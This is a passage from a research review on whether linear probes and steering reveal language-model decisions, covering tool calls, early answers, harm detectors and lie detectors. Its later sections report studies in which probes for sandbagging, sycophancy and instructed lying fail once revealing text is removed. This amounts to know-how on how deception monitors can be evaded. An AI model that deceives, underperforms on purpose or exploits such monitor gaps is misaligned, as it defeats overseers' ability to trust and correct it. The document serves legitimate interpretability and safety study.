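The control also has a gap. The researchers describe adding the unrelated direction "during generation", but they added the tool-call vector to the prompt as well. A closer control would have added the unrelated direction to the same tokens as the tool-call vector.

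The experiment shows that moving activations along a direction related to the probe's can change whether these models call a tool. It doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning. To do that, researchers would need to change only the activation that the probe reads, by about the natural gap between the classes, and then let the model reason without intervening again.

### Answers read before the reasoning

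Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used the mean difference for both reading and steering, which avoided the mismatch between directions. They studied five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none specially trained to reason. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

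The probe read the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Its AUROC for the model's final answer was at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and about whether behaviour was socially acceptable. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997, so it can't simply have been detecting the correct answer. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped the models most, its AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. This is what we would expect if the models worked out those answers as they wrote.

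Steering along the probe's direction often flipped answers that had been correct. As a control, the researchers steered along a random vector of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction and drawn afresh for each question. The control also flipped many answers, at rates that generally levelled off near 50%.

Cox and colleagues attribute this to a loss of reasoning ability. A model too disrupted to reason may guess, and a guess on a balanced yes-or-no question differs from the original answer half the time. If disruption makes the model guess in a fraction g of runs and doesn't change its answers in the rest, the flip rate is g/2, which can't exceed 50%. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than the control did in every combination of model and task. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, mainly because random directions affected them less.

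The excess over the control shows that the direction has a specific influence on the answer, but this experiment also leaves the timing open. Cox and colleagues added the vector only to tokens after the prompt, so the activation that the probe had read did not change. They also steered the tokens in which the model stated its answer, and they acknowledge that some of the effect may come from steering those tokens. They take no position on whether they edited a mechanism of early commitment.

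They do argue from the reasoning itself. Sometimes the steered model invented a premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and drew a conclusion that followed from it. Drawing that conclusion requires intact reasoning, so these cases are evidence against a general collapse of the model's abilities. In other cases the premises were true but didn't support the answer. One model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the claim that they were. This suggests that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer, although the result would be the same if steering had directly changed the final words.

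Many of the flipped answers fit neither pattern. In a sample of 200, a language-model judge found that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Those replies look more like the general breakdown that the control was meant to rule out.

In a separate test without steering, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, and at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. So the models rarely needed their own reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, between 52% and 78% of answers changed on the anachronism task, even though the early probe was nearly perfect there. The early state was enough to produce the answer when nothing contradicted it, but later text could still change it. However, GPT-5 wrote the misleading reasoning, and the models might seldom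 have produced anything like it themselves.

Cox and colleagues also tested a model trained to reason, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Steering along either the probe's direction or a random one flipped few answers, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models may rely more on the reasoning they write. If so, this is a clear case of a probe predicting an answer that doesn't depend on what the probe reads. But the steering may have failed for technical reasons. GPT-OSS 20B routes each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. They did flip tool choices in two other reasoning models, so not all reasoning models resist steering.

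### Choosing a control direction

The flip rates of 0% and roughly 50% in these controls show how much the choice of control matters. A single random direction is rarely enough as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered narratives towards or away from social events, and a random direction reduced the share of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at the next. The probe's direction had a much larger effect, but another random direction might have given a different baseline.

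*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. If a direction is supposed to represent Paris, adding it should make words for Paris more likely relative to words for Tokyo. A direction built the same way for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither. For tool use, a comparable test might add a direction for asking the user a question and check whether it leads to questions rather than tool calls.

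Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering directions with three controls across four models and seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery. The first control was a random direction of the same length. The second was the mean difference recomputed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples, which keeps the examples but makes the labels meaningless. The third was a random direction scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. On average, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero.

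Raj takes this as evidence that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but not that the direction is the only mechanism behind the behaviour. The result also came from questions with two fixed answers. When the models wrote freely, steering towards refusal did not raise the average refusal score, which was 2.51 out of 4 with steering and 2.62 without it.

### Changing one activation by a natural amount

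Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, came much closer to a clean causal test. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.

The researchers first patched the layer 24 activation at the last token of each "write" prompt into the run on the matching "discuss" prompt. The model then opened a tool call in every held-out pair. Next they computed the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. Adding this vector once, at the same layer and token, led to a tool call on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it on the "write" prompts stopped every call.

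The marker that opens a tool call had an average score of 25.1 on the "discuss" prompts and 32.3 on the "write" prompts. Adding the vector raised the "discuss" average to 32.5, almost exactly the level at which the model calls a tool without intervention. The size of this change matters because it left the steered model much closer to its normal range than in experiments that add 12 times the class gap.

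The vector also worked on requests to search the web, query a database and send email, once the researchers had adjusted its length. A random vector of the same length changed none of those choices. Results were weaker in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of tool calls and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0% of these choices, respectively. The state therefore matters in realistic runs, but the model still made most of the calls when the vector was subtracted.

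Gong and colleagues also studied how the state arises. With a neutral request, the surrounding instructions alone produced an average tool-call probability of 0.85, and verbs such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. When they disabled the five internal features that contributed most to this suppression, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts. An apparent decision to call a tool may therefore largely be the absence of a signal that no tool is needed.

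The experiment used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, so the changed activation comes just before the marker that opens a tool call. At that point, being about to call a tool is the same as being about to write the marker. It remains untested whether a state with this much control exists before several hundred tokens of reasoning.

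## The view that a probe shows only what information is present

Gong and colleagues changed a single activation to get their evidence that it controls tool calls. A sceptic about probes thinks such evidence always has to come from something other than the probe. On this view, a probe's score alone shows only what an outside classifier can extract from an activation, not whether the model uses that information.

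Suppose a researcher trains a probe at layer 15 of a 28-layer model to recognise harmful requests, using labels from human experts, and then replaces the weights in layers 16 to 28 with random numbers. The model now writes gibberish, but the probe's score stays the same because neither the labels nor the activations at layer 15 depend on the later layers. The score therefore can't measure anything those layers do.

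The argument is weaker for probes like Howard and colleagues', whose labels record whether the model refused. Scrambling the later layers would change those labels, so a high score shows that the activation correlates with what the later layers usually produce. But those layers might produce a refusal because of one feature of the request while the probe detects another that tends to accompany it.

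### Control tasks and selectivity

A model computes each activation from the text, so an activation can't hold more information about a property than the text does. If x is the text, h the activation and z the property, then

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The wording of a request usually contains what a reader needs to judge whether it is harmful. If the activation preserves that wording, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can work out the answer for itself.

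Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe learns for itself. They used ELMo, an older language model, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew "preposition", every "cat" counted as a preposition. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Then

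selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the non-linear probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore poor evidence that ELMo had computed the parts of speech. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels, so using a linear probe reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

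Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy without showing anything about grammar.

Control tasks don't transfer directly to refusal or deception. They work for words because the same words appear in training and testing. Most prompts appear only once, so a probe can't have memorised a new prompt's random label. Any probe will therefore score about 50% on balanced labels, which makes the control too easy to beat. Belinkov (2021) makes the same general point about properties of whole sentences in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method.

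A useful control shuffles labels only among examples that share a feature the probe might recognise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For refusal, a researcher could shuffle labels among prompts on the same topic. A probe that only recognised topics would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

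### Information that serves no purpose

A probe can pass its controls and still read information the model doesn't use. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on a task that involves tracking whether a count is odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. These results rule out memorisation as the explanation for the probes' accuracy, but they don't show whether later layers use the information.

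Belinkov traces the difficulty to how researchers build probes. They train the model on one task, freeze it, and then train the probe on another. The probe's training makes no use of the model's original task. The survey describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some property, as if every sentence were in the past tense. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

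Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, similarly found that early in training, linear probes could detect answers that the Pythia models couldn't yet give. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the probes recovered the correct answers with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. The largest model's own output scores had an AUROC of 0.524 early in training, barely better than guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on the answers in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

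Fully trained models show the gap as well. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared a probe's readings with the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about cause and effect. From the same activation, the probe answered correctly about 97% of the time and the model about 50%. In the cases that give the paper its name, the probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported, while the model gave the one that common sense suggested. If we called the probe's reading a decision, we would have to say that the model decided on one answer and gave the other.

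### Erasing what the probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT needs the information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

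Before any erasure, BERT's accuracy was 94%. It was so high because the input in this version of the test included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
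| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries give this view its strongest support. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, yet BERT predicted words very slightly better after they were erased. Parts of speech count against the view, since erasing them harmed BERT's predictions much more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations shows very little, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in each activation, and almost any removal on that scale would ruin the model's predictions.

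Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was about −0.09. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's performance doesn't indicate how important a property is to the model. But raw accuracy is a poor measure of how much a probe has found, because guessing alone is 86% accurate on names. If we rank the properties by the probe's gain over guessing instead, the correlation rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to rely on either figure, and erasure also removed the most directions for the properties with the most labels, which accounts for some of the damage.

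The experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that the most readable layer is the most important one. With the target word hidden from BERT, erasing information about coarse parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. Sometimes probe accuracy is the same at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, although interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

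A sceptic can't treat harmless erasure as proof that the model doesn't use a property, either. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the layer where the researchers erased them, and erasing them from middle layers did reduce its accuracy when the word was hidden. Erasure also removes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers largely rebuilt the information. Some researchers instead disable individual features within a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a truth probe shared with the model affected far more outputs than the features that mattered only to the probe.

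### Counting shapes in images

The clearest demonstration that a probe can read information the model doesn't use, and can miss information it does use, comes from image recognition. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch a token. It takes its answer from an additional token called CLS. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained such a model to count up to ten black shapes, which it did without error on the test images. They used linear probes to find which tokens carried the count and patching to find which tokens affected the answer.

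In the final layers, probes on the tokens for the shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but patching did change the answer. For example, the researchers took an image of two shapes, A and B, and a copy with B removed. They moved the activation for A from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. Shape A looked the same in both images, but the model now answered two instead of one.

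Probes could also recover the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the model kept updating the token in between, which weakened the effect of earlier patches.

They used one small model and simple artificial images, and they tested patching on only 20 pairs. The middle-layer activations also seem to carry a rough count rather than an exact one. In a test with three shapes, patching one shape's token into an image that contained only that shape raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. A probe trained to name the exact number would score badly on a rough count. Even so, the low score wrongly suggested that the tokens didn't matter, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a model doesn't encode a property.

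The result in the final layers follows largely from the design of the model. After the last layer, only the CLS token can affect the answer. Language models have a similar limit, because later tokens can't access the last layer's output at earlier tokens. Information that a probe finds in that output at the end of the prompt can influence the first token of the reply, but it can affect the rest only through that token.

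Neuroscientists have faced the same problem in animals. Katz, Yates and colleagues (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016) recorded from two brain areas, LIP and MT, while monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving. Neurons in LIP predicted the animals' choices better than neurons in MT, with average scores of 0.70 and 0.54 on a measure equivalent to AUROC. But silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by a statistically insignificant 3.7%. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022) later silenced a larger part of LIP and did find a bias in the monkeys' choices. The bias faded within a few hundred trials although the neurons stayed silent, which suggests that other areas had taken over.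 Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, 2026) found that one signal that predicted choices persisted after they silenced the neurons around it, so it probably came from another area and had no part in the choice.

### Why easy extraction is still some evidence

A defender of probes can agree that the presence of information shows very little, but argue that it matters how easily a probe finds it. The attention and MLP steps in a language model both begin by taking weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, much as a linear probe does. If a linear probe can read a property, the next layer can probably read it in one step, whereas reading it from the raw text might take a whole network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a related argument about a classifier's last layer. The output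 step is linear, so the network has to make the classes linearly separable before that step, and a linear probe is a natural way to look for them.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how easily a property can be extracted from activations. The measure is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its mistakes. A property that needs a complicated probe takes more bits than one that a simple probe can extract just as accurately.

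There is some evidence that models are more likely to use properties that probes can extract easily. Belinkov's survey cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that the more easily a probe could extract a property by this measure, the more the model's predictions tended to be consistent with it. The survey also covers a study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a verb's subject was singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, so the probe had apparently found something the model used.

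But information can be easy to extract even if the model never learned to make it so. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy when they replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, only 0.9 points lower than on the first trained layer. A probe for a refusal or a tool call should therefore score higher on the trained model than on an untrained network, and higher than on its control task, before its score counts as evidence that the model uses the information.

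How much evidence it then provides depends on how often models encode things they don't use. By Bayes' rule,

odds of use after the result = odds before × P(good probe | used) / P(good probe | unused).

Suppose a probe passes these checks for 90% of the properties that a model uses and 60% of those it doesn't. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model uses a property by 1.5, raising a probability of 50% to 60%. If only 10% of unused properties passed, a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. Ravichander and colleagues' experiment is a reason to think that the share of unused properties that pass may not be small.

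Even strong evidence that a model uses the information wouldn't show what the model uses it for. A model that encodes how harmful a request is might use that information to decide whether to refuse, or only to word its explanation after deciding to refuse.

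## Whether the probe reads the decision or cues that accompany it

Suppose every harmful request in a probe's training data begins "Write a guide to" and every harmless one is a question. The probe can score perfectly by recognising that phrase, a surface cue that correlates with the label but isn't the property of interest. Ordinary shuffled-label controls don't expose the problem, because the phrase predicts the true labels. The model's own output can mislead in a similar way, since a reading taken just before the model writes a name may reflect that name, regardless of the answer the model ends up giving.

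### Harmful phrasing without the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested whether probes for harmful requests depend on surface cues in *False Sense of Security* (2025). They trained probes on the activation at each prompt's last token in open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each training set paired one collection of harmful requests with one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections.

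A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the models, did nearly as well as the probes. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of collections. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may rely on similar patterns, but this result alone is weak evidence. If word counts are enough to separate two collections, a probe that detects harm and a probe that detects wording will both score close to 100%.

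To tell these apart, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these requests, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the model and datasets. Most of these false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the originals.

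The table gives the share of harmless requests that the probes flagged. GPT-4o made these harmless requests from the harmful ones in AdvBench and HarmBench.

| Model | AdvBench, dangerous words replaced | AdvBench, also reworded | HarmBench, dangerous words replaced | HarmBench, also reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
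| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The requests were meant to be harmless in both versions, so the phrasing must account for most of the difference. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would be a useful further test. If the probes still flagged the reworded requests, they would be detecting some harm as well as phrasing.

Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe requests in XSTest. These requests use alarming words harmlessly, as in "How to kill a Python process".

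These failures are unsurprising because the harmful and harmless training requests came from different collections. The probe rarely had to distinguish harmful content from the phrasing typical of the harmful requests. Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm but the probes don't use this understanding. When asked directly, three of the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of requests correctly. But these were the original requests, where the wording also indicates the answer. To show that the models can distinguish "bomb" from "bread" where the probes can't, the researchers would need to ask the models about the edited requests.

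A surface cue can contribute to a model's decision to refuse. A model might refuse the Python question because of the word "kill", and XSTest tests for such refusals. A probe that responds to the word would then be wrong about harm but might be right about the refusal. Wang and colleagues labelled prompts by harm and did not compare the probe readings with what the models did. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against claims that a model recognised harm than against claims that it was going to refuse.

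### Requests from unfamiliar sources

The probes also missed most harmful requests from collections outside their training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained with harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions flagged 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 5.8% of the harmless requests in another collection, so it barely distinguished them. Across seven models and two training sets, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from new collections.

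More varied training data seems to help a lot. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 17 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, trained probes on 16 and tested them on the one left out. When that was AdvBench, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of the dataset's harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught 15% or 42%, depending on which collection of harmful requests they were trained on. The two setups differ in other ways, but a probe that has to separate many kinds of harmful text from many kinds of harmless text can rely less on the style of any one source.

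Even so, Fomin's probes did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same sources and 0.912 when the test source was new. Across the four models tested, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Surface cues are an obvious possible cause of the drop. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from its activation with 89% accuracy. Because 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensated for the removed ones, and does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop.

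A misplaced threshold can also make a probe look worse than it is. At the default threshold, Fomin's Llama probe caught only 43% of the requests in HarmBench. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later found that a similar probe on the same layer of the same model ranked HarmBench requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so their lowest scores may understate how much information about harm the readings still contain.

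David and Fomin also partly answer the charge that probes detect only trigger words. They added a short instruction after the user's message and took the probe reading at the end of it. One version told the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They tested the probes on nine datasets containing attacks, holding out each in turn, and the added instruction improved the AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe already scored near the maximum.

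The wording of the classes hardly affected the ranking. Asking Llama to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either, raised the score by 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean changed it by −0.1. The gain therefore can't come from words such as "malicious" in the instruction. Naming the real classes did matter at a strict threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. There, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by 19.6 points, whereas the A-or-B version lowered it by 8.4.

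The mean difference provides more direct evidence against pure source recognition. David and Fomin computed it from all but one of the attack sources and used it to separate the remaining source's attacks from harmless prompts. Without any added instruction, the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, so attacks from different sources must have had something in common. For Gemma it was 0.74, rising to about 0.93 with any added text. The common feature could still be a style typical of safety benchmarks, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probes read real harmfulness.

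Their software adds the instruction to a temporary branch of the computation, takes the reading and discards the branch before the model replies to the user. This is useful for monitoring because it leaves the reply unchanged. It is a drawback for studying decisions, though, because the activation that the probe reads plays no part in producing the reply, as in Oldfield and colleagues' controls.

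### Lies that share a script

Deception probes have the same problem when the text includes the instructions that make a model lie. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's true and false answers about geography and tested it on science and history. The AUROC was 1.0, as it was for every other pairing of the three subjects.

Every lie, however, came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that detected the game would transfer perfectly between subjects without detecting lying. Nyoma acknowledges this and later trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 when the model family also changed.

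Those scores suggest that the probe had learned something beyond a single template. But in both games the model is told to say something false, and the probe might have learned to recognise that instruction. The scores don't show whether a probe transfers to lies the model tells without being instructed to.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines what happens without such instructions in experiments on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or passages of written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

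They also trained models to show the behaviours without ever describing them. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

A model trained to sandbag might do so through different internal states from a model instructed to sandbag. A probe could then fail on the trained model even if it had read the decision itself, rather than accompanying cues, in the instructed one. Either way, a low reading would not rule out sandbagging in the trained model.

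Some probes still work after the most revealing text is removed. *Telling FIBS* describes two cases in which Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answered a multiple-choice question whose prompt contained a hint. In one, the hint pointed to C, the correct option, and the model chose C. In the other, the hint pointed to D, and the model argued for D. Both times, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but its visible answer did not.

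The researchers then removed the reasoning, asked a follow-up question and filled in "Yes" as the model's reply, which was true in the first case and a lie in the second. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that the lie got a higher probe score than all 197 honest cases from this model, and the honest reply got a lower score than all 197 deceptive ones. The probe can't have relied on the reasoning, but the remaining text still contained clues. A reader who knew the right answer would notice that the model had argued for a wrong option the hint had suggested.

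### The name about to appear

Filtering the text a model has already seen doesn't remove signals about what it will write next. Han and colleagues compared two readers, one for the next candidate and one for the final answer, to address this problem.

In their main task, DecisionDepth, the model solves short puzzles by following rules to choose among several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so its position doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers kept only runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one in its reasoning and then answered correctly.

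Both readers take their activation just before the model writes the wrong name, where the upcoming name and the eventual answer always differ. If the model is about to write "Bob" but will eventually answer "Alice", a reader that detects upcoming names should find Bob, and one that detects a settled answer should find Alice. Each reader reduces the activation to four numbers, does the same to a representation of each candidate, and scores how well each candidate matches the activation.

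The targets need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds with probability 1/K. The next name is never the right answer in these examples, so a reader that had learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed with probability 1/(K − 1). For five candidates, the baselines are 20% and 25%. Han and colleagues subtract the average baseline from each accuracy and compare what is left:

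gap = (accuracy for next name − its baseline) − (accuracy for final answer − its baseline).

For Qwen3.5-4B,

gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70.

The probe for the next name beat its baseline by 73 percentage points, while the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by less than 4, too little to pass the researchers' test for a real signal. Llama-3.1-8B gave a gap of about 0.58.

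A probe could already read the next name from layer 20 of Qwen's 32 layers with 90.6% accuracy, against 21.2% for the final answer. The gap therefore isn't limited to the last layer, which supplied the original activations and has to prepare the next word. At layer 16, neither the next name nor the final answer was readable.

The reader identified the final answer with 18.2% accuracy sixteen tokens before the conclusion named it, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the name, accuracy had fallen back to 38.9%. A settled decision would presumably still be in place at that point, so the brief peak looks much more like preparation to write a word.

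### When the final answer is easier to read

In their counterexample, Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions, using a reader that could combine activations from all the reasoning so far. The final answer was much easier to read from these activations than the next option.

Part of that difference could arise because the final answer stays the same throughout a run, while the next option keeps changing and is therefore harder to predict. But the answer reader was clearly detecting something about the model's own choice. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the reader recovered the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. It also beat its baseline by 40 points before the reasoning had mentioned any option by letter.

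Copying the most recently mentioned option would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points, so the reader wasn't just repeating recent text. These checks make the counterexample convincing, although they were chosen after the main result was known. Han and colleagues still don't treat being able to read the answer early as evidence of when the model committed to it.

To find out what had reversed the order, the researchers tried to test both models on both tasks with the same type of reader. They couldn't complete the comparison because the readers for the next name didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 such readers improved on their training data. The earlier, simpler reader had found the next name with 96.6% accuracy, so an unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that information is absent.

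One half of the comparison worked. Qwen3.5-4B had strongly favoured the next name on the puzzles, but on the exam questions it favoured the final answer, at least at the earlier of the two layers tested. This result was exploratory and used rules that the researchers wrote after a training check had failed. If it holds, the difference between the models can't be the whole explanation.

The type of question may matter more. A model can recall the answer to many exam questions before it reasons, but it may have to work through a puzzle first, and until it has worked out the answer there is no decision for a probe to find. Llama-3.1-8B solved 17.8% of the DecisionDepth puzzles when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 51.1% when it reasoned first. Cox and colleagues' early probes likewise did worst on logic puzzles.

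### Planted answers and a failed steering test

A low score for the final answer could simply mean that the reader was too weak. To check, Han and colleagues added a representation of the correct candidate to the puzzle activations, then refitted the reader for Qwen3.5-4B with this added signal at different strengths.

| Strength of planted signal | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| Full | 97.5% |
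| One tenth | 31.7% |
| One thirtieth | 24.9% |
| None | 22.1% |

The reader could therefore detect quite a weak planted signal, and the unmodified activations contained less of that signal than the weakest one planted. But the model might represent its answer in a different form, and the test did not measure how well the reader would detect that. The check also worked less well on a set of public logic puzzles, where a signal planted at one tenth strength left accuracy at chance. A low score on those puzzles is therefore weaker evidence that the model had not chosen an answer.

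The researchers then tried to test whether the model used the information the readers decoded, by steering activations at layer 20 to favour a different candidate. They would interpret the results only if steering at the point where the model states its answer changed that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about what the model uses. Steering just before wrong candidates did change the next token in 20 of 400 cases, which shows that the intervention was affecting the model.

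They had more success with patching, which they ran as an exploratory test. They replaced the activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, versus 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without intervention.

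This is what we would expect if the activation controlled the next name but had little effect on the outcome. But a whole activation from just before a name contains whatever the model needs to write that name, so the 70.0% isn't surprising. The researchers also hadn't decided beforehand how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect. The patching result supports the distinction between the two targets, but it doesn't show whether the model holds a decision, or where.

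### Building the alternatives into the test

The most reliable way to deal with a surface cue is to collect examples in which the cue appears without the property, or the property without the cue. For example, a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, could learn to detect multiple-choice formatting if it were trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore varies the purpose and format of prompts independently.

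| | Test of the model | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
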